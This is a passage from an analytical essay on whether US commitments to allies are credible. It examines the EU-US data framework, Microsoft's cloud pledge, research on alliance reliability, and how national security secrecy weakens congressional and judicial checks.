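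President Joe Biden responded to the second defeat in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which required the intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate for a list of legitimate objectives. The order also created a complaint process that avoids the problem of standing, because complainants do not have to show that anyone has spied on them. An official in the intelligence community examines the complaint first. The complainant can then go to a new Data Protection Review Court, which can order the agencies to correct a violation. The reply does not reveal whether there was any surveillance. Based on these changes, the Commission approved the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

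Despite its name, the review court is part of the Justice Department. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government and may dismiss them only for specific causes, such as misconduct. The attorney general also decides which countries' residents may complain, and can withdraw that right. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who brought both earlier cases. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, it objects that the review court's independence rests entirely on an order that a president can change at any time.

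A president can change part of the protection in secret. The order lets the president add to the list of objectives when new threats arise. The Director of National Intelligence must publish any addition unless the president decides that doing so would endanger national security. An EU official reading the published list therefore cannot know whether it is complete. This exception lowers q, the term in the inequality for the chance that others expose and punish a breach.

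The EU relied partly on an American watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for information it could not get itself. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* (2025) explains that the board checks whether intelligence programmes follow the rules, and that the Commission uses the board's reports to judge whether the agencies keep to the framework. The board is supposed to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, one of whom was already about to leave. That left one Republican, and The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though its staff could continue work already under way.

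Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law that created the board does not explicitly require a president to have a reason for dismissing its members, but in May 2025 a district judge inferred that requirement from the board's structure and purpose and ordered the two men reinstated. The D.C. Circuit suspended that order on 1 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the appeals court thought the government would probably win, because senior officials serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. It also followed the Supreme Court's view that leaving a dismissed official in power does more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Under that rule, a president can disable a watchdog for as long as the lawsuit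 lasts, even if the courts eventually find the dismissals unlawful.

The two members' position got worse on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commissioner. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The oversight board's case was apparently still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to preserve the board's independence. If the president wins, Congress may be unable to fix the problem with a clearer statute. A watchdog whose members the president can dismiss is not a separate check in Tsebelis's sense, even with its own office and budget.

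The framework has survived its first challenge in Europe. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the whole case. It ruled on the substance without first settling whether Latombe had standing, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers*. American protection had to be "substantially equivalent" to Europe's but did not have to be identical, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025).

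In practice, the judgment supports the framework less than it seems to, because the judges assessed the Commission's decision on the facts and law of July 2023. They reviewed the promise as Biden had made it, before the removals. The Commission is responsible for monitoring later changes, and BCLP's *The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* stresses that it can keep reviewing the framework as American law develops. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the arrangement "vulnerable to shifts in Washington".

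Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The official notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (EUR-Lex, 2025), lists the United States among the parties, so a European court is again examining American surveillance with the American government taking part. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

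Europeans disagree about how much *Slaughter* matters. The framework relies on the Federal Trade Commission to police the companies that join it. noyb counts 259 references to the agency in the EU's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. In July, the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework, which Duball reports is under "ongoing assessment". A European Commission official replied that the ruling chiefly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That distinction is fair, and noyb's conclusion goes too far for the surveillance safeguards, which had a different legal basis. But *Slaughter*'s reasoning that a president must be able to control executive bodies makes it harder to trust a review court inside the Justice Department.

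The Commission has its own reasons to be patient, since cutting off the data would hurt both sides. More than 3,700 organisations used the framework in November 2026, and many European companies depend on American cloud services. Trump could have revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but his administration has kept and defended the framework. With r close to 1, the public part of the promise has held because American companies would lose business if it failed. The EU has much less protection against secret changes, which would put that business at risk only if somebody exposed them.

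### Microsoft's promise to sue

European governments also feared that Washington might order American companies to stop serving them. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would quickly challenge any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and would sue if necessary. *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025) reports that Microsoft wanted to reassure customers worried about transatlantic tensions.

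The pledge solves the problem of standing, because Microsoft would lose revenue and could sue in its own name. Winning would be harder, because such an order would probably rest on IEEPA, whose power to block or prohibit transactions survived the tariff ruling. But IEEPA exempts personal communications and informational materials. In September 2020 a federal judge relied on these exemptions to stop a ban on new downloads of the Chinese-owned app TikTok, hours before it was due to begin. Microsoft could try the same argument for email and documents. The argument would be less persuasive for computing power rented to a foreign defence ministry, where judges would also be more likely to defer to the president on security.

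Microsoft's history shows that Congress can undo a company's victory in court. In 2013 American prosecutors used a warrant to demand emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The company refused, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. In March 2018 Congress passed a law that extended such warrants to data held abroad. Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dropped the case without deciding it.

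The pledge also covers only the most extreme case. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, notes that it doesn't cover warrants for data. Microsoft reported 115 such warrants in six months for content stored outside the United States. The pledge also doesn't cover cutting off a single customer. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The president could put pressure on one ministry or official in the same way without issuing the order that Microsoft has promised to fight.

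Smith also said that if Microsoft was losing in court, it would let European partners use computer code stored in Switzerland to keep services running. This promise may be worth more than the promise to sue, because it lowers g, the gain from a breach. Washington gains less from cutting off a service that Europeans can run themselves. But the order might forbid Microsoft to hand over the code, and partners would still need the staff and equipment to run it. They would be safer if they received the code and practised using it before any dispute began.

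## Whether democracies keep their promises better than other states

A partner cannot test a promise in advance, but it can study whether democracies have kept their past promises. This question is old. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, begins with the oligarchs who seized power in ancient Athens and told the Spartan king that he would find them easier to deal with than the "inconstant commons". Machiavelli wrote that all historians shared this low opinion of popular government, but he disagreed. He thought republics kept their agreements far better than princes, who broke treaties for very small advantages.

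Modern researchers have mostly studied military alliances, because governments put them in writing and the texts survive. Much of their evidence comes from a dataset called Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, which lists what each alliance since 1815 required of its members.

### How long alliances last

Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, including those between a democracy and a non-democracy. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, also linked liberal government to longer alliances in a sample of 207.

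An alliance can last for decades because nobody ever attacks its members, and it can end without anyone breaking a promise. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 bilateral alliances signed from 1816 to 1989. Only 34 per cent ended in a violation. Members replaced 25 per cent with new agreements, 16 per cent had served their purpose, and 11 per cent ended when an outside power conquered a member. Leeds and Savun still concluded that democracy seems to make violation less likely.

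They also found that governments were more likely to end an alliance early if a member's power or internal politics had changed substantially since the signing. These are historical versions of the power shift and type shift problems. A change in power can matter in either direction, because a state that grows weaker is less useful to its ally, while one that grows stronger may prefer to be free of the alliance.

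Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object that long alliances may be a sign of weakness. They argue that a democracy's informal commitments are unusually hard to believe. Most voters do not find it worthwhile to follow foreign policy closely, so organised interest groups have more influence over it, and each new government may favour different groups. A democracy therefore gains more than other states from putting a commitment into a treaty, and has more reason to keep the treaty in force. Democracies would then have long alliances even if they were no more willing than other states to fight for their allies.

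### Whether allies join the war

A more direct test is what governments do when an ally goes to war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) noted in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that early counts implied a state at war could expect its allies to join it only about 25 per cent of the time. But many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and an ally that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has not broken a promise.

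Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, took the terms of each treaty into account and found that states honoured their commitments about 75 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies were more likely than democracies to violate them, and major powers were more likely than minor ones. Leeds had expected both results because non-democracies and major powers lose less by breaking an agreement. In the inequality, this means a lower c, the punishment for a breach. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted broken promises, as in the later work with Savun.

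Leeds's findings on democracies and on major powers support opposite predictions about the United States, which is both. They also cover a period before the United States joined NATO or any of its other current alliances. They do not show that democracy would outweigh power in a state much further ahead of its partners than any in the sample.

Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at whether members of defence pacts joined any war in which an ally was fighting, and found that democracies did so less often than other states.

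Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) explain in *Careful Commitments* how both results could be right. Democracies attach more conditions to their treaties, and Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis ignores those conditions, so it can count a democracy as breaking a promise when the treaty didn't require it to fight.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Wars that the treaties cover | 40 | 60 |
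| Covered wars that they join | 32 | 42 |
| Other wars that they join | 6 | 4 |
| Share of covered wars joined | 80% | 70% |
| Share of all wars joined | 38% | 46% |

The democracies keep more of their promises, but their allies more often fight without them. Leeds's measure is the better guide to whether a government keeps its word. An ally choosing a protector may care more about the last row, although it can read the treaty in advance and see which wars it does not cover.

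The dispute is not completely settled. Gartzke and Gleditsch also ran a test that did take the treaties' terms into account, using an early, incomplete update of the treaty data, and found that democracies violated their alliances more often. Chiba and colleagues reply that this result disappears under the research design Leeds used in 2003. They add that an unpublished paper by Leeds and a co-author, which used the same data and allowed for other known causes of violation, found no significant difference between democracies and other states. So there is good evidence that democratic alliances last longer, but weaker evidence that democracies are more faithful once a war has begun.

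### Careful promises

Chiba and colleagues try to explain why so many alliances promise so little. Leaders who fear audience costs can promise only to consult their ally in a crisis, or promise to fight only in limited circumstances.

Britain and France made the weaker kind of promise in 1912. They agreed that neither government was committed to fight, though their military staffs would keep planning to fight together. Staying out of a war would not have broken the agreement. Britain did go to war beside France in 1914, but the French ambassador was unsure in the last days of peace that it would. The United States limited its obligations in a different way when it joined an alliance for South-East Asia in 1954. It promised to act only against "communist aggression", so it had no duty to help Pakistan, another member, in a war with India.

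Chiba and colleagues studied 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, of which 32 per cent required only consultation. The chance that an alliance required only consultation was 20 per cent when none of its founding members was a democracy, 35 per cent when half were, and 55 per cent when all were. These figures were calculated with other factors held at their average values, including how similar the members' interests were and how serious a threat they faced. The pattern remained when the researchers left out American alliances, or those of the Cold War.

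Democracies that did promise to defend one another were also more likely to attach conditions. This second result is less certain, because few defence pacts have only democratic members. Researchers also see only the terms every member accepted, not what each government asked for, so they cannot tell directly which government insisted on the conditions.

This is a selection problem. A state that promises only what it expects to want to do will have an excellent record, even if nothing would have stopped it from breaking its promises. It avoids making promises where g in the inequality, the gain from a breach, would be large, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave in those cases.

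Chiba and colleagues do not dismiss the restraint as an illusion, since they think leaders choose their commitments carefully because they expect consequences for breaking them. On this account, the most constrained states will also be the most selective. A partner can therefore learn more from a firm promise by such a state than from the same promise by a government that has nothing to fear at home. It can also learn from a refusal, since a democratic government that speaks warmly but will not sign a specific commitment may be leaving itself room to act.

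Democracies show the same caution outside alliances. Chiba and colleagues cite research showing that democracies are fairly open to mediation, whose outcome they can reject, but no more willing than other states to accept binding arbitration. They also describe how some states readily signed human rights treaties and then violated them badly, while states that expected their own courts and voters to enforce the treaties hesitated to sign.

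### Which states to compare with democracies

Geography may account for part of the difference between democracies and other states. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies tend to have other democracies as neighbours in peaceful parts of the world, where keeping an alliance is easy. When they modelled the danger of each state's surroundings together with its form of government, only the surroundings explained its reliability as an ally. Nieman's replication data cover alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001.

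If Nieman and Gibler are right, an alliance is least dependable where its members need it most. In a blog post, they point to NATO's eastern members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. President Joe Biden pledged to defend every inch of the alliance's territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. They read this as a sign that Poland doubted the pledge. Poland could also have been acting prudently, since a country next to an invading army has reason to arm itself even if it trusts its allies completely.

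Some autocrats also face people who can punish them. In a 2008 article on audience costs in autocracies, the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that a dictator has to worry about breaking public commitments if elites can unite to remove him and foreigners can see that they might. Single-party governments often meet both conditions. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him, and his handling of the Cuban missile crisis was among their complaints. Personal dictators usually do not meet both conditions, because they have filled the army and the party with people who depend on them.

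Like Schultz, Weeks measured how often the targets of threats responded with force. Targets resisted threats from single-party states about as rarely as threats from democracies, and resisted threats from personal dictators more often. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later objected that many incidents in these data involved no real threat, and that a target that did not fight had not necessarily given way. When they examined a narrower set of explicit demands, they found no democratic advantage. Weeks's reasoning about elites does not depend on that test, but it has still not been tested on promises of restraint. Chiba and colleagues accept that autocracies vary, but argue that democratic leaders lose more on average when they break a commitment.

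An average is of limited help to a partner dealing with one government. In a 2020 article, Hyde and Saunders argued that a country's form of government sets only a range for how constrained its leader is, and that leaders can move within it. Democratic leaders usually start with tighter constraints and find them harder to remove. But they can loosen them for a time, and an autocrat can accept new ones. Under the same one-party system, China's leaders limited the president to two terms in 1982, partly to prevent another Mao, and the legislature abolished the limit in 2018 under Xi Jinping.

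A Danish or Japanese official is therefore, in practice, comparing the current American government with their country's alternatives, which may be another protector, a group of neighbours or its own army. A general ranking of democracies and autocracies is of little use for that comparison.

### What weaker partners ask for

Governments that depend on the United States have acted as if ratification matters. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The American government did not submit the memorandum to the Senate, and the memorandum did not require anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

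In the peace negotiations of 2025 and 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for American security guarantees that Congress would approve. He said in December 2025 that Washington had offered guarantees for 15 years and he wanted up to 50. In January 2026 he said the text was ready to sign and would then go to Congress and Ukraine's parliament. Approval by Congress would give Ukraine a more secure promise than the one it received in 1994, though a later Congress could still refuse to fund it.

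Qatar accepted a guarantee that was weaker than a treaty but available at once. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas were meeting. Within weeks, Trump issued an executive order stating that the United States would treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. Like a defence treaty, the order mentions military action as a possible response. But Congress never voted on it, and any president can revoke it with a signature.

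In talks with the Biden administration, Saudi Arabia sought a defence treaty that would go to the Senate, as part of a larger deal in which it would recognise Israel. That deal stalled after the war in Gaza began. In November 2025 the Saudis instead signed a defence agreement with Trump that did not need a Senate vote.

These choices are good evidence that partners value the approval of American legislators, since asking for it means delay and the risk of a public defeat. But a government in danger will ask for every safeguard it can think of, so its request is poor evidence that approval makes the promise safe. The Saudi and Qatari cases show that such a government may also accept a promise without those safeguards. All three governments were mainly seeking protection against somebody else, and none was asking Congress to stop the United States from coercing it.

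Opinion polls measure that second fear better. In a Pew Research Center survey in the spring of 2025, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, but it was also the country they most often named as their most important ally. Trump had spent months imposing tariffs on Canada and suggesting that it become an American state, so many Canadians apparently expected both protection and coercion from the same government. In November 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that only 16 per cent of people in the EU countries it polled saw the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values. About 20 per cent called it a rival or an enemy.

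Experiments can show the effect of a broken promise more precisely than polls, which record opinions that may change with the next president. In a survey experiment for a University of Georgia dissertation, Leppo varied how reliable an alliance partner appeared to South Koreans. When the partner appeared unreliable, they trusted the agreement less and wanted less integration between the two countries' armed forces.

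European governments have begun to act on similar doubts. *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* (Besch and Varma, 2026) describes efforts to reduce Europe's exposure to American politics. Senior officials now openly discuss a European nuclear deterrent to supplement the American one, a payments system that avoids the dollar, and rules that favour European arms manufacturers. Such ideas would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. Besch and Varma attribute the change to Trump's claims on Greenland, his administration's support for far-right parties in Europe and its readiness to abandon Ukraine.

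These steps punish the United States by depriving it of customers and influence. Chiba and colleagues cite two studies which found that states with a record of violating alliances have more trouble forming new ones. But the United States is unusually hard to punish this way. Besch and Varma count about 70,000 American soldiers on European bases, and American companies hold 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing market. They expect Washington to keep much of its leverage without regaining Europe's trust, since the Europeans have few alternatives. They also think dependence on American technology, including AI, may become a greater source of leverage than military protection. In the inequality, c would then fall as partners' dependence grew, even if they had little faith in American promises.

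### The thin record on restraint

Most of the statistical evidence is about promises to fight beside an ally, or at least to consult it. A state can break these promises by doing nothing, whereas breaking a promise not to coerce an ally takes a deliberate act. States that reliably keep the first kind of promise may therefore not be as reliable about the second. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were reluctant to fight, which might even make them less likely to attack an ally, but nobody has tested this on a large sample.

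The promises in the data closest to self-restraint are those of neutrality and nonaggression. Chiba and colleagues left out pacts that promised only nonaggression, because these resemble agreements to manage a conflict more than alliances. Long, Nordstrom and Baek argue in *Allying for Peace* that allies should stay at peace for longer if their treaty forbids aggression, provides for settling disputes peacefully, or sets up joint military bodies and a permanent organisation. This is close to Ikenberry's argument about binding institutions. However, the duration of peace is a crude measure of restraint, because a stronger ally can take what it wants with tariffs or threats while the two countries still count as being at peace.

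A closer historical case comes from Latin America. The charter of the Organization of American States, signed in 1948, forbids members to intervene in one another's affairs for any reason and rules out even temporary military occupation. The Senate consented to it in 1950. In April 1965, during a civil war in the Dominican Republic, President Lyndon Johnson sent in American troops, who eventually numbered more than 20,000. He first said they would protect Americans there, and then that they would prevent a communist takeover. After the troops had landed, the organisation narrowly agreed to turn the operation into a joint force. Some senators protested, but that September the House voted by a large majority to endorse the use of force against communist subversion in the region.

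A specific promise of restraint, made with the Senate's consent, did not stop a president who thought the gain was large, and the House rewarded the breach. One Cold War case cannot establish how often this happens. The Dominican Republic was also a poor country in the middle of a civil war, and seizing territory from a stable European democracy would probably have met more resistance. But the case shows that c can be close to zero even with a treaty and an open press.

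The Budapest Memorandum shows how hard it would be to build a proper record of kept and broken promises. The United States and Britain made the same promise about Ukraine's borders as Russia and kept it, but neither wanted any Ukrainian territory, so their conduct does not show that anything restrained them. The three governments also promised not to use economic coercion to gain advantages from Ukraine. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week while it was pressing Kyiv to negotiate and seeking a share of the revenue from Ukraine's minerals. Ukrainians could reasonably call that coercion. American officials could answer that the United States had never promised the aid, and anyone counting broken promises would have to decide between them.

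## How national security secrecy disables the checks

Researchers can count only the broken promises that come to light, and the government would keep many of them secret if it could. In October 2013 Germans learned from a leak to the magazine Der Spiegel that American intelligence had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone for about a decade. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring her calls and would not do so in future. Neither Germany nor American voters could check this promise.

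Secrecy mainly lowers q, the chance that others expose and punish a breach. In the earlier example, the promise held because the government stood to gain 5 from a breach but could expect to lose 8. If secrecy cuts q from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is less than 5, so the promise fails even though the gain and the punishment are unchanged. The punishment would have to rise from 10 to 25 for the expected loss to equal the gain.

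Secrecy can also raise r, the chance that a breach gets past the checks, because Congress and the courts cannot stop a breach they do not know about. Even if a veto still stopped half of all attempts, the expected gain would be 2.5, against an expected loss of 2.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Some secrets damage the checks much more than others. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) calls a government secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence, so that nobody else can look for it, object to it or influence it. Most secrets fall between these extremes. Their depth depends on how many people know, how varied those people are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

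The atomic bomb shows that one programme can be both a shallow and a deep secret. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to develop new weapons in secret, so the existence of some weapons programme was a shallow secret. Hardly any outsiders could have expected a nuclear programme, so its existence was a deep secret.

The number of insiders matters because each might talk. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a breach, independently of the others, and that punishment always follows exposure. With n insiders, the chance q that a breach is punished is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.8 if 160 people know and about 0.2 if 22 do. The promise held at the higher value and failed at the lower one, so a government could make it fail just by telling fewer people.

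Pozen also considers who the insiders are, because real insiders do not act independently. If only the leaders of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) know of a plot to kill a foreign prime minister, they probably share a background and a habit of keeping secrets. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would barely increase the number of people who know, but their job is to enforce the law, and they might get the plot called off. Pozen also argues that disclosure matters much less once officials have carried out the plan.

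A foreign partner can allow for a shallow secret, but not for a programme it has no reason to suspect. The European Union, for example, can allow for secret additions to the permitted purposes of American surveillance because the published order mentions them.

### What Congress is told

Pozen thinks Congress rarely keeps deep secrets, partly because each party has a motive to expose the other. The rules on secret operations weaken this check by limiting how many legislators learn about the operations.

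A covert action is an operation abroad in which the government intends its role not to be apparent or acknowledged. The U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts.

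In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees. Congress created this option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Within 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or explain to the eight in writing why it is still too sensitive to share. Until then, the other committee members receive only a general description.

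The president can also begin a covert action without telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 but still allowed presidents to delay notice.

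These rules have improved on older practice. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described earlier notifications as oral, often cursory, and limited to the senior committee members and one or two of their staff. But the statute still requires only notice, not consent. A senator who objects cannot tell voters or the country concerned. If Congress refuses to fund an operation, the agencies may not spend money on it, but the eight would have to win votes from colleagues who do not know what it is.

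The covert action statute bans operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but has no equivalent rule for an ally's politics. In August 2025 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that at least three Americans with connections to President Donald Trump had run influence operations in Greenland, and Denmark summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen. DR's sources did not know whether the men were acting on orders. The statute would not forbid a president to order such a campaign, and as few as eight legislators might be told of it beforehand.

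Many secret operations fall outside these rules because the statute's definition excludes "traditional" military activities. In 2018 Congress put secret military cyber operations in that category, with separate reporting to the armed services committees. The president chooses whom to tell in advance about overt military operations. Republican leaders received advance notice of the June 2025 strike on Iran, but senior Democrats did not. In October 2025 the administration briefed Republican senators on its attacks on suspected drug boats without inviting Democrats. The rivalry that Pozen relies on stops working when only one party is informed. The administration told no congressional leaders in advance about the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president because, Trump said, Congress tends to leak.

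Weapons can be harder for Congress to track than operations. A special access programme is a US defence programme with stricter secrecy rules than ordinary classification. Another section of the U.S. Code bars the Defense Department from starting one until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees, including their defence subcommittees, and waited 30 days. It also requires reports on each programme's purpose and cost, but the secretary of defense may leave out information that would harm national security. The omitted information goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, at most a dozen people. According to an editorial note in the Code, a 2016 law ended the annual reports after 2021. Congress can still demand details when it votes on funding, but most members would be voting on a programme they cannot examine.

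### The state secrets privilege

Somebody harmed by a secret operation can try to sue, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, in a case brought by three widows over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified it, one victim's daughter found that it described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the equipment.

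The state secrets privilege can end a case. At the end of 2003, police in Macedonia mistook Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen on holiday there, for a terrorism suspect. The CIA flew him to Afghanistan and held him for about four months. He sued in the United States, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because neither side could argue it without state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights eventually ordered Macedonia, the weaker partner, to pay him damages for an operation that the United States had run.

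Allied prosecutors fare little better. Polish prosecutors were investigating a secret CIA prison in their country, and Abu Zubaydah, who had been held there, asked an American court to order two CIA contractors to testify for the investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. In 2022 the Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege, reasoning that official confirmation could damage the trust that foreign intelligence services need to cooperate with the CIA. In effect, the court protected one part of the Polish state from another. The secret was very shallow, since the public already knew the main fact, but the courts still could not act on it.

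### Executive orders as weak commitments

Any president can revoke an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, so a partner cannot be sure that these published rules will hold where Congress and the courts cannot reach. A Senate speech by Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, revealed a further weakness (Congressional Record, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, 2007). Whitehouse had read secret opinions by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally settles legal questions inside the executive branch, and he persuaded the administration to declassify three propositions from his notes.

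One was that a president who departs from an executive order does not have to issue a new one, because he has not violated the order but "modified or waived it". Whitehouse pointed out that an executive order was then the only legal limit on wiretapping Americans abroad, so the government could drop the limit without changing the published text.

Some officials disagreed with this approach. Michael Mukasey, who became attorney general in November 2007, wrote to Whitehouse that the "appropriate course" would be to amend the order or issue a new one, according to emptywheel's *Whitehouse Sniffing Around Bush’s Executive Orders* (2007). But he was describing good practice and did not say the law required it. Whitehouse and another senator later proposed a law requiring public notice, as emptywheel's *Whitehouse and Feingold Strike Back at Pixie Dust* (2008) reports, but Congress did not pass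 it. Later administrations may have taken a stricter view, but a foreign government could not be sure of that when the opinions are secret.

The danger depends on the kind of promise. Trump's order on defending Qatar is a performance promise, and Qatar would notice if it were attacked and the United States did nothing. Joe Biden's order limiting surveillance of Europeans is a restraint promise, and a president could secretly stop following it without changing the text Europeans see.

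### The Quebec Agreement

Secrecy can also destroy a promise that the president's successors might have been willing to keep. On 19 August 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed in Quebec to develop the atomic bomb together. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the two countries never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. It also committed them to share research fully, except that a joint committee in Washington had to approve how they shared information about building large plants.

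Britain needed this promise because it had been ahead in the science in 1941 but could not afford the factories. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British showed no enthusiasm when Roosevelt first proposed a joint project. By the time they wanted one, the Americans had overtaken them. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell did not want to be at the mercy even of a trusted neighbour.

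In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war until both chose to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt, who died the following April, never told any member of his government about this second agreement.

President Harry Truman at first renewed the promise. In November 1945 he signed a short statement with the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic adviser, Arneson, describes how this cooperation failed. Britain wanted help with reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. Attlee complained that Britain had given up its own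 wartime work and was entitled to the results. The negotiators could not easily write a clearer agreement, because the United Nations Charter might have required them to register it, which would have made it public.

Meanwhile Congress was writing a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Truman signed the McMahon Act that August. It allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data and barred the exchanges that the United States had promised Britain in the Quebec Agreement. McMahon and his colleagues did not know about that agreement when they wrote the law.

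Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The joint committee on atomic energy then learned that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb, and that Britain was receiving half the uranium from the Congo while the American programme was short of it. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the agreement. Britain lost its veto over the bomb, and the United States obtained most of the ore. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. By then Britain had secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

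Churchill told the British Parliament that he showed the agreement to McMahon on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). By his account, McMahon immediately replied that his Act would never have existed if he and his colleagues had known of the agreement. Churchill was recounting a private conversation while blaming Attlee for the loss of the agreement. But McMahon also said publicly that nobody had disclosed the agreements to his committee when it framed the law.

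The public statement shows that Congress acted in ignorance, but not that it would have acted differently if it had known. The spy scandal had made legislators anxious to keep atomic information in the United States, and Truman was reading the promise narrowly before the Act passed. Some legislators might have been more angered by Britain's veto than impressed by its contribution. But a debate in 1943 or 1945 would have shown Britain how much support the promise had while Britain could still bargain.

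Secrecy also made it hard for Britain to protest. Churchill said that he had wanted to publish the agreement after leaving office but that Truman had strongly appealed to him not to. Attlee asked how he could have known that the administration had not told its own senators. Attlee's own party had been only partly informed, and Hansard records Churchill accepting that the War Cabinet in London had not received the details. Neither legislature knew of the agreement, so neither had approved it, and nobody outside two small groups could punish its breach.

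### The reporting law and Nixon's letters

By the late 1960s many senators thought that presidents had drawn the country into Vietnam through promises Congress never approved. In June 1969 the Senate adopted the National Commitments Resolution, which stated that a promise to help another country with American forces or money should rest on a treaty, a law or a resolution of both chambers. The Johnson and Nixon administrations opposed the resolution even though it was not binding. A Senate subcommittee then uncovered secret commitments to several countries, including Laos, Thailand and Ethiopia. In August 1972 Congress passed the Case Act, which required the executive to send it the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days. Secret agreements would go only to the foreign affairs committees.

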